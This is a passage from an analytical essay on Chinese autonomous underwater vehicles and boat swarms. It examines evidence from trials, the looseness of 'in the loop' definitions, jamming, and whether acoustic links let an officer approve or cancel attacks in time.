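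According to the South China Morning Post, Liang and his colleagues wrote that such vehicles mostly worked alone but could patrol in packs after technical upgrades. The article also attributes to Liang the bolder claim that Chinese vehicles have improved since the trial and can coordinate their movements as a fleet and attack one target from several positions at once. Both statements could be true if the vehicles had shown this ability in tests but normally worked alone. However, the article gives no date, place or number of vehicles for any group attack, so the packs are better treated as a plan than as a demonstrated ability. The article also mentions a version that could lie on the seabed until a war began, which raises the question of how long an order to attack stays valid.

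### What the Submarine Academy leaves to people

Ma and colleagues discuss what software would have to do before a vehicle could make attack decisions well, but they report no trial. They consider merging data the main problem. The vehicle has to combine sounds, images and temperature readings, which differ in format and noise, into one consistent picture without help from a person. It also has to predict how an opponent will react in water whose properties it does not fully know. With more variables, the calculations take longer and may never reach an answer. Established decision methods do not solve this, because they tend to be either fast or credible, but not both.

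The authors want machine learning to help with all of this. They would train the software on large amounts of simulated data and a small number of real trials, so that it could respond quickly at sea and adapt to situations no one had written a rule for. But they concede that machine learning does not yet represent knowledge or reason logically well enough for engineering use, and they recommend combining it with older simulation and optimisation methods. Training mainly on simulated data is also risky, because the software would first encounter on patrol anything the designers had left out, such as an unusual fishing vessel or a research submarine.

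They do give people a part. They describe a semi-autonomous mode with the commander "in the loop" and an autonomous mode with the commander "on the loop". The terms are the usual ones, but both definitions are looser than the common English definitions:

| Term | Common definition | Ma and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The system cannot fire until a person approves | The commander can intervene in the launch as circumstances require |
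| On the loop | The system fires by itself, but a person watches and can stop it | The equipment carries out the launch by itself, and the commander only monitors |

A commander who *can* intervene may not have to approve anything. The definition of the semi-autonomous mode allows a vehicle either to hold its fire or to go ahead if no message arrives. The Chinese word for monitoring in the other definition, 监控, can also include control, so the commander may also be able to stop a launch, though the paper does not spell this out. A reader who saw only the words "in the loop" in this paper could easily credit the navy school with a stricter rule than the one it describes.

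The paper says that in both modes, people have very limited power over the launch compared with a crew aboard a submarine. It therefore calls handing authority to an autonomous weapon a very serious matter, and insists that the weapon's decisions must be accurate and trustworthy. It offers methods for dealing with uncertain data, slow decisions and weak perception, but none specifically for trust. Better data and faster software might make the decisions more accurate, but a commander would still not know when to rely on those decisions or who would answer for a mistake.

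The vehicles are less alone in the mission examples than the general argument implies. Far from home, they receive instructions from a shore command centre or a command vehicle, either by sound or by surfacing to use a satellite. In waters closer to China, they may surface at intervals to report and collect orders, and after finding a target they may 听令自主攻击, roughly "attack autonomously on orders". On this reading, someone else gives permission and the vehicle carries out the attack itself. The coastal patrol example includes no order.

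However, an order need not come from a person. The command vehicle in the first example is also unmanned. A person has authorised the attack if that vehicle passes on a decision from an officer ashore, but not if it makes the decision itself from other vehicles' reports. A log that recorded only that the attacking vehicle had waited for an order would not show which had happened.

Ma and colleagues also make a point that helps opponents of autonomous firing. They write that an unmanned vehicle is relatively cheap and risks no crew, so it usually faces little urgent threat and can prepare an attack properly instead of rushing. Later they stress that it has to decide fast. Both can be true, because a target can leave even when it poses no danger, but they weaken a familiar justification for automatic weapons, which is that a warship's last-ditch gun has to fire within seconds or the ship may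 be hit. An unmanned underwater vehicle that waits loses a chance to attack or, at worst, is destroyed without any deaths aboard.

Poor communication under water is the main reason for leaving the decision to the vehicle, but the same environment also makes it hard for the vehicle to perceive its surroundings clearly. Chen and colleagues note that sonar images have low resolution and contain little information, and that no mature theory existed for recognising objects in them. Five years later, *Review of multidisciplinary design optimization and development for large-scale UUVs* (Yan, Zhang and Xu, 2026) still lists autonomous control with weak sensing and weak communication among the main problems of large underwater vehicles, along with energy and reliability on long voyages. Yan, Zhang and Xu all work at Harbin Engineering University, where Liang's team had reported its success.

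### 116 vehicles in a swimming pool

On 29 August 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University put 116 small underwater vehicles into its swimming pool. SlashGear's *Chinese Team Earns New World Record Using A Swarm* reports that Guinness World Records officials watched and certified the result. The university developed the vehicles with Xi'an Tianhe Maritime Technologies, a subsidiary of a private defence contractor.

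Each vehicle, a TH-618, is 61.5 centimetres long and weighs just over 5 kilograms. It has four propellers and a camera at the front, and can travel 30 kilometres or run for about eight hours. The team put the vehicles into the 50 by 20 metre pool one at a time. The vehicles then followed a preset route for 34 minutes and covered 500 metres without human intervention, using their cameras to correct their course.

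Keeping 116 vehicles moving in the pool for half an hour was an achievement in control, since each would have had less than nine square metres if all had been at the same depth. But their average speed was only about 0.25 metres per second, or half a knot, roughly a quarter of the speed implied by their range and endurance. Moving slowly gave them more time to detect a neighbour and turn away.

The university called the test a breakthrough in large-scale coordinated navigation, in a statement that Engadget reported via the South China Morning Post. The English version describes a cluster of "hundreds" of vehicles, which overstates 116 and may be a loose translation of a phrase meaning "about a hundred". The university also lists abilities such as following terrain, recognising landmarks and hovering, but the published accounts do not show that all 116 vehicles did these things in the pool.

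The Guinness title, "most autonomous underwater vehicles operating simultaneously", is narrower than the university's statement because it does not require the vehicles to cooperate. In principle, 116 vehicles that each followed a separate route and avoided collisions would qualify.

It is also doubtful whether the vehicles exchanged messages. Engadget reports that they navigated by visual data alone, and neither Engadget nor SlashGear describes any communication between them during the test. SlashGear mentions acoustic communication only as part of the university's two decades of research. Acoustic messaging among 116 vehicles would have been a separate and difficult achievement, because the vehicles would have had to share limited bandwidth and sound echoes strongly off pool walls. The university would therefore have had good reason to publicise it.

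Vehicles can coordinate without messages if they watch one another. Engadget writes that the vehicles carried out a series of formations, which might mean that each kept its place by looking at its neighbours. SlashGear says the cameras were used to adjust the planned path when something blocked it, in which case a vehicle could have treated its neighbours simply as obstacles. Neither account mentions a test of whether the others would fill the gap if one vehicle left its place. The event shows that many vehicles can share a small space, but it is unclear whether they formed a swarm in the strict sense.

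A swimming pool is normally clear, still and well lit, and its walls and floor give a camera reference points. Chen and colleagues write that seawater absorbs light and that the lost detail makes camera detection less accurate. In cloudy coastal water, a vehicle might lose sight of its neighbours altogether. Currents would also strongly affect such small craft. A current of half a knot, which is ordinary at sea, would have matched the vehicles' average speed in the pool.

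To follow a preset route, a vehicle also has to know where it is, and satellite navigation doesn't work under water. A vehicle that can't see any landmarks has to estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the errors build up. If the estimate drifts by 1 percent of the distance travelled, it is off by 5 metres after 500 metres and by 300 metres after 30 kilometres. Chen and colleagues describe a remedy in which a few vehicles carry expensive navigation equipment and the others correct their position estimates by measuring their distance from those vehicles. This requires the vehicles to communicate, or at least detect one another, over a distance, which the pool test did not demonstrate.

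### Groups at sea

Chinese teams have operated several groups of underwater vehicles at sea, though in much smaller numbers. *Development and Prospects of Networking Technologies for Autonomous Undersea Vehicles* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review from the university that ran the pool test, lists the main ones. It also mentions an Austrian system of 41 vehicles that was tested underwater in 2015, so large groups were not a new idea.

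| Date | Vehicles and developer | Number | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Haixiang gliders, China Ship Scientific Research Center | A plan for five; number used not given | Measured the ocean in formation |
| August 2017 | Haiyan gliders, Tianjin University | Not given | Helped to observe a large ocean eddy |
| 2019–2020 | Explore 100, Shenyang Institute of Automation | "Several" | Measured the ocean as a network linked by sound |
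| 2021 | Sea Wing gliders, Shenyang Institute of Automation | 8 | Observed the western Pacific as a group |
| July 2021 | Yongyi vehicles, Northwestern Polytechnical University | 3 | Switched quickly between a triangle and a line; place not given |
| 2017–2021 | Mixed network, Zhejiang University | 54, of three types | Observed eddies, measured underwater sound and detected targets |

The Explore 100 trials are especially relevant to underwater swarms, because Yu and colleagues write in their review that the vehicles worked as a network through acoustic communication. This goes further than anything reported from the pool, even though far fewer vehicles took part. Yu and colleagues do not specify what the vehicles communicated. The vehicles may have sent each other their positions and changed course in response, or only passed measurements along to a ship.

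Zhejiang University built a network with 54 vehicles in a project of several years, but the review does not state that all 54 were ever in the water together. The largest group in the list with a clear number and a clear location at sea is eight gliders, though that entry is slightly confusing because it names an Indian Ocean research programme but places the group's work in the western Pacific. Gliders also cooperate slowly. People ashore can send them a new course whenever they surface, so they can cover a large area of ocean as a group without making many decisions among themselves.

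This may explain why Chen and colleagues judged in December 2021 that Chinese work on underwater swarms was still mainly theory and simulation, even though several of these trials had already happened. They were looking for groups that organise themselves, and many of the trials were surveys by vehicles with planned tracks. They had also submitted their review a year earlier, before the 2021 trials. More recently, Yan and Guan wrote that the theory for groups combining aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles was still incomplete.

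The Yongyi trial came closest to the military problem in purpose. According to Yu and colleagues, the university developed this line of vehicles to detect underwater targets in shallow coastal waters, and studied how they could track a target by themselves and search as a group. But the milestone reported in the review is a quick and accurate change of formation by three vehicles. As with the boats at the Hong Kong-Zhuhai-Macao Bridge, the published result concerns formation, while finding and tracking a target is an aim of the research programme.

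### One hunter, many swimmers

The evidence for an underwater pack that picks its own targets comes from separate experiments. The 2010 attack trial used one vehicle, and the 2026 pool test used 116 vehicles but gave them no target to find. Success in both would not show that a pack can hunt. A lone vehicle only has to interpret its own sonar, whereas a pack must also work out whether two members have detected the same submarine or different ones, without knowing exactly where each member is. If two vehicles each misjudge their own location by 300 metres, a single submarine could appear in their reports as two, several hundred metres apart.

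Researchers at Harbin Engineering University are working on part of this gap. *Forward-looking-sonar-based recognition and tracking method for small targets in UUV formation operations* (徐, 尹 and colleagues, 2026) addresses the trouble underwater vehicles have in continuously recognising and tracking small targets from long range to close range. It appeared in the same journal in which Liang's team reportedly described its trial. The two papers do not contradict each other, because a small object is harder to follow than a noisy submarine, but the newer one suggests that target recognition was still far from solved sixteen years after the trial.

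A pack could, in principle, make better decisions than a single vehicle. Suppose three vehicles, each as accurate as the one in the earlier example, listen to each sound, and the pack classes it as an enemy submarine only if at least two of them do. If their mistakes are independent, the share of other sounds wrongly classed as submarines falls from 2 percent to about 0.12 percent, and the chance that an alarm is correct rises from 19 percent to about 81 percent. This improvement is a better argument for sending vehicles in groups than any record for swarm size, but it requires the vehicles to exchange messages.

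It also depends on the vehicles making different mistakes. Three vehicles from one factory would probably run the same software, trained on the same simulated sea. If one mistakes a merchant ship's machinery for a submarine's, the other two may well confirm the error. In the worst case, they always make the same mistakes, and an alarm confirmed by all three still has only a 19 percent chance of being correct.

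## The view that a person must keep the decision to fire

Several vehicles running the same software can agree on a target and still be wrong, which is a strong reason to have a person decide whether to fire. Such a rule is easy to write, and the US Office of Naval Research had one for its 2014 boat swarm. Several Chinese papers on crewed and unmanned ships fighting together are vaguer. They call for people to command the machines or be able to step in, but neither requires a person to approve each attack. At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2022, China proposed banning "unacceptable" systems, which among other features cannot be stopped once they start, while allowing highly autonomous ones that stay under human control.

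### Commanding, intervening and approving

An officer can command an armed boat without having to approve each shot (being "in the loop") or being able to call one off (being "on the loop"). An officer on a frigate might give the boat an area to guard and a rule for using its gun, and the boat could then fire on any vessel that fits the rule without contacting the officer again. A navy could truthfully describe all three arrangements as human control.

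China unveiled a missile-armed unmanned boat, the Watcher II, in 2018. Cheung and Au write that it was the second unmanned boat to test-fire a missile successfully, after an Israeli one, and that it can hit small and medium-sized targets around islands. They do not report who authorises a launch.

*Research on collaborative control of manned/unmanned boats on the surface* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between crewed and unmanned ships along the OODA loop, a standard military model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. It applies this division to joint reconnaissance and joint attack. Two of the four authors belong to PLA Unit 92942 in Beijing and two to Harbin Engineering University. The scheme could easily include a rule that the crewed ship decides whenever the next act is a shot. The abstract refers to a specific division of labour but does not mention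 approval of an attack.

In *Research on Cooperative Combat Based on Man-machine Combination Intelligence*, Shan, Pei and Liu propose that people and machines make decisions together in naval battles. Shan belongs to PLA Unit 92941 in Huludao, and the other two work at an engineering institute in Beijing. All three expect this approach to speed up decisions and improve awareness of the situation and the use of resources. Like the reasoning of Qiu's team, this argument rests on performance, so it justifies keeping an officer only until the software performs better alone. Someone who believes that a person must answer for a killing would keep the officer even if that made the force slower.

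The Submarine Academy's 2023 torpedo paper contains the most direct passage on firing, a warning about handing authority to a weapon. The passage does not prohibit doing so, and neither of the control modes that Ma and colleagues define clearly requires a commander to approve a launch. They cite a 2017 study of weapon control by Su Jintao for those definitions, so the loose wording may be older than their paper. The US Naval War College, which translated the paper in 2024 as *Discussion on the Requirements and Methods of Intelligent Decision-Making in Torpedo Attacks*, identifies Ma as a professor who specialises in underwater launch.

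Less technical Chinese texts follow the same pattern. The task orders in the 2023 PLA Daily article on mixed formations are a form of command. The order to encircle in CCTV's report on the L30 patrol is closer to approval, but it concerns a police manoeuvre.

None of these authors states that a person must approve each attack at sea. They may take it for granted, as engineers often do with rules that others write. Navies also keep their rules of engagement secret, so the Chinese navy may have a stricter rule than its researchers describe. But engineers cannot design for an unwritten or secret rule, and an approval step would be hard to add to a boat built without one.

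### When the swarm works around its officer

A rule that a person must approve each shot can fail even when everyone means to follow it. *Maritime Manned/unmanned Collaborative Systems and Key Technologies*, the 2024 survey, describes a contradiction between a system's autonomy and its controllability. The survey comes from four researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which later ran the 116-vehicle pool test. The abstract gives no example of the contradiction, but the eight boats guarding an anchorage can serve as one.

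The boats have surrounded a vessel. The officer sees fishing nets on its deck in the picture from boat 3 and orders boat 3 to hold its fire and back away. The group's software detects a gap in the ring and sends boat 4 to fill it, as it would if boat 3 had sunk. If the job of firing goes with the position, boat 4 now has that job. It may request the officer's permission again, or, if the group already has permission to fire, it may shoot. The software is working as designed, because the swarm is meant to carry on after losing a member, but it doesn't distinguish the officer's correction from a loss.

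The remedy in this case is to apply the officer's refusal to the fishing vessel instead of to boat 3, and to send it to the whole group. All eight boats then have to identify the vessel the officer meant, which is difficult when two contacts pass close together. A boat might also miss the message, which is dangerous if the boats may fire unless they receive a refusal. Requiring permission to fire on each vessel gives the officer much firmer control, but some justified shots will never be fired.

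The survey identifies two further contradictions, between more intelligent systems and the constraints of the sea, and between how crewed and unmanned vessels cooperate and the existing arrangements for joint tasks. It predicts that future systems will become more intelligent, more modular and more sparse. The abstract does not define "sparse", but if it means fewer vessels spread over more water, the links between an officer and the boats will get longer and the first contradiction will get worse. The survey also lists challenges in scale, variety of platforms, security and intelligence. The abstract offers no remedy for the conflict between autonomy and control.

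*Research Progress on AI-Driven Decision and Control of Maritime Unmanned Systems* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists weak interpretability, the difficulty of working out why a trained model chose an action, among the problems of AI at sea, and collaboration between people and machines among the remedies. Better interpretability would help the officer at the anchorage see how weak the evidence against a vessel was. But an explanation takes time to read, and even a clear one may not give the real reason for the model's choice.

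The way engineers measure progress can make the conflict worse. *Evolution of U.S. maritime unmanned systems*, a Chinese comparison of American, Ukrainian, Israeli and Iranian craft, grades autonomy by the complexity of the environment and the task, and by the degree of interaction between people and machines. Such scales usually grade a machine higher the less it depends on people. A boat whose gun stays locked until an officer approves would rank below an identical boat that fires by itself, although the first might be the better weapon. If a navy asked its suppliers for the highest grade, they would have to remove the need for an officer's approval.

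### What a jammed link does

Chinese analysts have studied Ukraine's attacks in the Black Sea. According to Cheung and Au, they found that boat swarms are not yet fully automated and still depend on remote control by microwave radio, and that the boats may stop functioning or become uncontrollable if an enemy jams the link. Cheung and Au cite articles by Zhang Jiakui and colleagues (December 2024) and Tan Fuguo and colleagues (August 2025) in a Chinese journal on underwater warfare. In 2021, by contrast, the Global Times claimed that six boats could decide "completely on their own". Both accounts could be accurate if the newspaper meant a demonstration and the analysts meant swarms fit for war, but the analysts had less reason to exaggerate what the boats could do.

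A rule that a person must approve each shot accepts that a boat may stop and become useless to its owner when it loses contact. The rule is meant to avoid a different failure, in which the boat continues with its last order and might attack something the officer would have spared. A stopped boat is harmless to others unless it drifts into a shipping lane.

How easily an enemy can jam the link depends on where everyone is. Radio power weakens with the square of distance in open space, so at the boat's receiver the ratio of the jammer's signal to the controller's is roughly

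J/S = (Pⱼ/Pₛ)(dₛ/dⱼ)²

where Pⱼ and Pₛ are the power that the jammer and the controller send towards the boat, and dⱼ and dₛ are their distances from it. If the boat is 20 kilometres from its controller and 5 kilometres from an equally powerful jammer, the jammer's signal is 16 times stronger. If the distances are the other way round, it is 16 times weaker. A radio that hops between frequencies, or an antenna that listens mainly in the controller's direction, can tolerate a much stronger jammer, but the geometry still favours whoever is closer to the boat. Control by radio is therefore weakest just where an attacking boat does its work, close to the enemy.

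Jamming also affects the two directions of the link differently, because it acts on the receiver. The jammer 5 kilometres from the boat may be 25 kilometres from the controlling ship, where its signal would be a little weaker than the boat's video if the jammer and the boat transmit at the same power. The officer might keep watching the boat approach a vessel after the boat has stopped receiving orders. An officer who relies on cancelling a mistaken attack would then see the mistake but be unable to stop it.

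Ukraine's operators steer their boats largely by satellite, and Cheung and Au report that most shipboard jammers work poorly against satellite links because the jammers were designed for sea-skimming threats. They also cite an estimate by Zhang and colleagues that roughly half of Ukraine's boat attacks up to the end of 2024 achieved significant military results. Boats steered by people can therefore succeed against an enemy that has strong reasons to jam them. But thirty boats with an operator each are not a swarm, and a swarm that sent all its video by satellite would need far more capacity.

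### Two conclusions from one weakness

One response to a fragile link is to keep the boats in contact with people by shortening missions, placing a controller nearby or improving the radio. The other is to build boats that depend less on the link. The same facts support both responses, and an author's choice depends on how much they value having a person in control.

Cheung and Au report a proposal on the first side that crewed fleets, unmanned fleets and drones should fight together. They attribute it to a journal of the state missile maker CASIC, but their note cites a magazine article by Wei Yuejiang and a 2024 paper by Hu, Xie and colleagues, *New Breakthrough in USV Warfare Mode in the Russo-Ukrainian Conflict*, on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University journal site. Such a fleet would bring officers closer to the boats, but Cheung and Au describe the proposal as a way to fight. The abstract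 of Hu and colleagues' paper covers the boats' military value and technical features and does not mention human control. The presence of people in the fleet is not enough to show that Hu and colleagues favor human approval.

孙, whose defensive screen would strike on detection, takes the other side. His abstract justifies the craft's autonomy by the need for a quick response. It does not mention jamming, but craft that decide for themselves would also suffer less from a jammed link. *Evolution of U.S. maritime unmanned systems* draws on both sides, since its lessons for China include smarter communications and autonomous planning. Cheung and Au do not report which side the two teams that described the weak link take.

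A boat that loses contact has to steer itself, but it does not have to fire. As with the loss of a command ship, the boats could keep moving and searching while their weapons stay locked. This would address most of the analysts' worry about boats becoming useless or uncontrollable, since a boat that keeps tracking a suspect and returns with pictures remains useful and controllable.

The serious objection to this rule is that an enemy would know how to disarm the swarm. An attacker approaching a harbour could switch on a jammer and sail past thirty boats that are not allowed to shoot. The rule is therefore easiest to justify when the swarm adds to other forces. If a crewed ship or a shore battery stands behind the boats, the tracks and pictures they send before the jamming starts are still useful, and a powerful jammer reveals its own position. If the boats are the only defence, the defenders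 could lose the harbour because of the rule, and a wartime commander would be tempted to drop it.

### The forecast for American unmanned ships

*Development of Unmanned Surface Vehicle in U.S. military and their operational application* (Zhou, Xie and Zhang, 2024) gives some idea of what Chinese military researchers consider practicable. It reviews American programmes and exercises and concludes that US unmanned ships will continue to rely on remote operation from command centres ashore or on other ships, while their autonomy gradually increases. Zhou and Zhang work at the strategy think tank of China's National University of Defense Technology, and Xie serves in a PLA unit in Guangzhou.

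The forecast concerns the United States and is not a recommendation to the Chinese navy. It is still informative because the authors expect people to stay at the controls even though the programme they describe is accelerating and well past its early trials. They evidently do not think money and years of testing have made remote operation unnecessary. But "remote operation" may refer mainly to steering, and the forecast that autonomy will rise gives no limit. The abstract does not mention approval to fire.

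Zhou and colleagues expect the ships to spread out ahead of the fleet to detect the enemy, carry weapons for others, or serve as explosive boats. How hard it is to keep a person in charge of firing depends on the job. A ship that only detects the enemy has nothing to fire. A ship carrying missiles for others will usually need target data from elsewhere before it can launch, so an officer can send approval with the data, which adds little delay.

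The explosive boat is the hard case, because steering it into a ship is the attack. Apart from the fuse, it has no trigger that an engineer could lock. An officer who approves the attack when the boat is 2 kilometres away has about a minute and a half, at 40 knots, to change the decision, while the boat nears the enemy's jammers and its link gets worse. A meaningful rule would have to specify how close the boat may come before someone approves the attack, and whether it turns away or explodes if the link fails after approval.

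Torpedoes raise a similar problem. A crewed submarine can fire a torpedo that trails a thin wire, which the crew can use to correct its course. Ma and colleagues write that an unmanned vehicle is too small, and its sensors too limited, to use wire-guided torpedoes as a crewed submarine does. They recommend torpedoes that find the target by sound, fired two at a time to raise the chance of a hit. An officer ashore who approved such a launch could not correct either torpedo afterwards, even if a clearer report arrived.

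## Whether a human order can reach the swarm in time

The four views of the human role rest on different assumptions about communication. An officer who only sets the task needs to reach the swarm occasionally. An officer on a crewed ship who directs the swarm as events unfold needs a link that works most of the time. An officer who approves each shot has to receive a question and return an answer at a particular moment. Ma and colleagues, at the Submarine Academy, think an underwater vehicle cannot count on any of these kinds of contact. Whether an order arrives in time depends largely on the medium it travels through, air or water, and on how many vehicles share the channel.

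### Radio, satellites and relays

Boats near one another can use very high frequency (VHF) radio. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous formation control technology for unmanned marine vehicles*, put its data rate at up to 1 megabit a second. They recommend it for short distances and warn that weather and interference affect it.

Radio range follows the rule of thumb given earlier for a command ship, which includes the slight bending of radio waves towards the ground. This bending extends their reach as if the Earth were a third larger. Two small boats with antennas 2 metres above the water can communicate over about 12 kilometres, and a ship with an antenna at 25 metres can reach one of them at about 26 kilometres. Waves shorten these distances. If both small boats sit in troughs that lower their antennas by a metre, the range between them drops to about 8 kilometres until they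 rise again.

Boats can also pass messages down a line. Eight boats at 10-kilometre intervals would extend the link to 70 kilometres, but if one of them sank, its neighbours would be 20 kilometres apart and out of contact. At 5-kilometre intervals the neighbours could still reach each other, but the line would cover only half the distance.

For boats within radio range, transmission delay is too short to justify taking a decision away from a person. A radio signal covers 26 kilometres in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and a 50-kilobyte picture (400,000 bits) takes 0.4 seconds to send at the full VHF rate, far less time than the officer will spend looking at it. Range does limit human control, as does jamming, which Chinese analysts identified as a weakness of Ukraine's boats.

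A satellite can relay messages to boats beyond the horizon. Li and colleagues put the data rate below 500 kilobits a second for the frequency bands they consider, and list long delays and blind zones among the drawbacks. A geostationary satellite orbits nearly 36,000 kilometres up, so a question and its answer take about half a second, in which a boat at 40 knots travels 10 metres. That delay would make it awkward to steer the boat past a pier, but it would not stop an officer from approving or refusing a shot. Capacity is the tighter limit, because if thirty boats shared 500 kilobits a second equally, each would need 24 seconds to send the picture. Satellite services in higher frequency bands carry much more, so this figure applies only to the equipment in the comparison.

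The aerial relay described earlier needs no satellite, and a drone flying at 500 metres could connect two small boats almost 200 kilometres apart. Yan and Guan give drones this job in mixed groups, but point out that a drone must stay light to fly efficiently, which limits the equipment it can carry.

None of these signals gets far into the sea. The Chinese review *Research Progress and Development Trend of Air-Sea Cross-domain Communication* divides the possible connections into direct links through the surface and relays that float on it, and says that crossing the surface smoothly is still very difficult. The oldest direct link is very low frequency radio, which navies use to reach submarines. *Development of Underwater Wireless Communication Equipment Technology* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that these signals usually penetrate more than 20 metres of seawater but can carry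 only slow telegrams and short orders. Still lower frequencies reach submarines below 80 metres, but at around 0.01 bits a second, or 100 seconds per bit, so navies use them to tell a submarine to come up and collect its messages. The transmitting antenna is tens of kilometres long and the submarine trails another of more than a kilometre, which rules the method out for a small vehicle.

Light carries data quickly underwater, but only over short distances. According to Li and colleagues, underwater lasers can carry 10 to 20 megabits a second at 100 metres if the beam stays on its target and the water is clear enough. Magnetic links work over tens of metres. Over longer distances, a submerged vehicle has to use sound.

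### What sound can carry

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, roughly 200,000 times slower than radio through air. Yan and Guan identify two smaller sources of delay, the time the equipment takes to process a signal and errors in measuring when it arrived. The speed of sound also changes with temperature and salinity, so the delay varies slightly.

Liu and colleagues, in a review from the China Ship Scientific Research Center, explain why an acoustic signal often arrives damaged. Water absorbs high-pitched sound much faster than low-pitched sound, which leaves only a narrow band of frequencies for long distances. Waves, ships and, in some shallow waters, the claws of farmed shrimps and crabs add noise. Echoes from the surface and seabed arrive after the direct signal. An echo that travels 30 metres farther arrives 20 milliseconds late, so at 2 kilobits a second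 it overlaps data sent 40 bits later. Movement also stretches or compresses the signal. A vehicle approaching at 5 knots shifts the pitch by about 0.17 percent, whereas a boat at 40 knots shifts a radio signal by less than 0.00001 percent.

Engineers can correct for much of this, and Liu and colleagues list several working systems. The table adds the time each would need to send a 125-byte text report (1,000 bits) and a 50-kilobyte image. The sizes are illustrative, and the times exclude the signal's travel time through the water.

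| System | Distance | Bits a second | Text report | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teledyne Marine ATM (US), slowest setting | Over 6 km | 80 | 12.5 s | 83 min |
| Harbin Engineering University, on the Wukong vehicle | 15 km | 2,000 | 0.5 s | 200 s |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, Danjiangkou | 10.8 km | 4,500 | 0.2 s | 89 s |
| Sonardyne Modem 6 (UK) | Up to 5 km | 9,000 | 0.1 s | 44 s |
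| Teledyne Marine ATM (US), fastest setting | Over 2 km | 15,400 | 0.06 s | 26 s |

Distance alone does not determine the rate, since the slowest link in the table is much shorter than the longest. The Wukong result comes from the Mariana Trench, where a steep path through deep water probably avoided many of the echoes that affect a shallow, horizontal path, and the Danjiangkou result comes from a reservoir. A catalogue setting meant for bad conditions is not directly comparable with a good trial result, and links in a swarm spread across a noisy strait could be slower than either Chinese figure.

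Harbin Engineering University has also sent data horizontally over 100 kilometres, with about one wrong bit in 10,000. Liu and colleagues consider that link suitable for remote commands to underwater vehicles. The error rate shows why they mention commands and not pictures. If errors fall at random, a 1,000-bit order has about a 90 percent chance of arriving intact, while a 50-kilobyte image would contain some 40 errors. Extra check bits let the receiver repair some of the damage. They matter even more for an order, because a vehicle should reject a garbled order rather than obey it.

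Better equipment will not remove the limit at such distances. The maximum error-free rate of any channel is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Liu and colleagues put the usable bandwidth at 100 kilometres at only 1 kilohertz. If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, even a perfect system could send no more than about 3.5 kilobits a second.

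### One vehicle, then twenty

Suppose a vehicle is 15 kilometres from an officer's ship and has a link of 2 kilobits a second. A very short question takes 10 seconds to arrive, and the answer takes another 10. An image takes 200 seconds to send and arrives in full 10 seconds later. These values are illustrative, although the distance and rate match the Wukong result. With these delays, the officer could not steer the vehicle around a rock but could still make many less urgent decisions.

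Now put twenty vehicles at the same distance. They all use the same water, and if two messages arrive together, the ship may understand neither. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Review of Underwater Acoustic Communication and Network Technology*, describe the rules that networks use to share a channel, one family of which gives each vehicle its own time slot. In the simplest version, each vehicle sends for half a second and the next one waits until that message has reached the ship. With n vehicles, a full round takes

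T = n(L/R + d/c)

where L is the length of a message in bits, R is the data rate, d is the distance and c is the speed of sound. For twenty vehicles this is 20 × (0.5 + 10), or 210 seconds. The officer's picture of any one vehicle can be three and a half minutes old before the next update begins to arrive. In that time a submarine at 10 knots moves more than a kilometre.

The vehicles take turns reporting, so most of the 210 seconds is spent waiting for sound to travel. If several messages could travel at once, timed to reach the ship one after another, twenty half-second reports could arrive in about 20 seconds. The vehicles would need synchronized clocks and good estimates of their distances from the ship. Yan and Guan report that underwater clocks drift, and that changing delays and interference spoil the measurements used to correct them. A real network would therefore need gaps between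 messages, and its round would probably take between 20 and 210 seconds.

A timetable cannot do the same for images. Sending twenty of them takes 67 minutes, even if the channel is never idle. To show the officer a new image from every vehicle once a minute, the swarm would need about 133 kilobits a second. Li and colleagues put acoustic links at 1 to 100 kilobits a second, and the upper end is realistic only over short distances. The shared channel therefore rules out close supervision of the whole swarm more decisively than travel time does, because the twenty images would take more than an hour to send even if sound travelled instantly.

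Lost messages lengthen exchanges. If each message has an 80 percent chance of getting through, a question and its answer both get through only 64 percent of the time. Each failure adds at least 20 seconds, because the ship has to allow time for an answer before it asks again.

### Which decisions remain with the officer

The next table is for one vehicle at 15 kilometres with the channel to itself. The times in it include 30 seconds for the officer to consider a report or an image, and half a second to send an order.

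| Decision | What crosses the water | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse after a text report | Report up, answer down | 51 s |
| Approve or refuse after an image | Image up, answer down | About 250 s |
| Cancel a task or an attack | Order down | 10.5 s after the officer sends it |
| Change the search area | New boundary down | 10.5 s, plus the time to confirm it |

An officer can approve an attack in under a minute based on a short report. The submarine in the earlier example takes half an hour to cross a 10-kilometre circle, which leaves enough time for that and even for sending the image. The delay also does less harm than it would in steering, because the officer is judging what the target is, and that does not change in 51 seconds. Meanwhile, the vehicle can keep tracking the target and work out the aim for itself. The main danger is that it loses the target while it waits,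 picks up a different vessel and applies the approval to that one. Any approval should therefore identify a particular track, and should lapse if the vehicle loses it.

These numbers weaken the claim by Ma and colleagues that an armed vehicle has to decide for itself whether to attack, at least within 15 kilometres of a ship or relay and in reasonable conditions. The claim could still hold for a vehicle that is hundreds of kilometres from any listener or has to stay silent. A vehicle that answers by sound also reveals its presence to an enemy. Engineers evidently take this risk seriously, since Liu and colleagues describe methods that disguise messages as whale or dolphin calls or hide them in ship noise.

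A text report such as "Submarine, bearing 040, confidence 92 percent" fits easily into 125 bytes, but it gives the officer only a conclusion, a weakness noted earlier for boats. An officer might refuse approval after seeing from a patrol schedule that a friendly submarine is due in that area, but without such outside knowledge, approval is close to a formality. The image allows a better decision but takes five times as long to send. If four vehicles need a judgement at once, the last image arrives nearly 14 minutes after the first vehicle began sending.

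Cancelling suits an acoustic link much better, because one broadcast can address every vehicle at once. But if each of twenty vehicles independently has a 90 percent chance of receiving it, the chance that all of them do is only 12 percent. Three broadcasts in a row raise this to 98 percent and take just one more second. In practice a passing ship might drown out all three, so it would be safer to spread them over several minutes, though this would delay the stop. The officer will also not know at once which vehicles have received the order, since twenty confirmations in turn take another 210 seconds under the simple timetable. And a cancellation helps only if the officer has learned that something is wrong, which depends on slow messages from the swarm.

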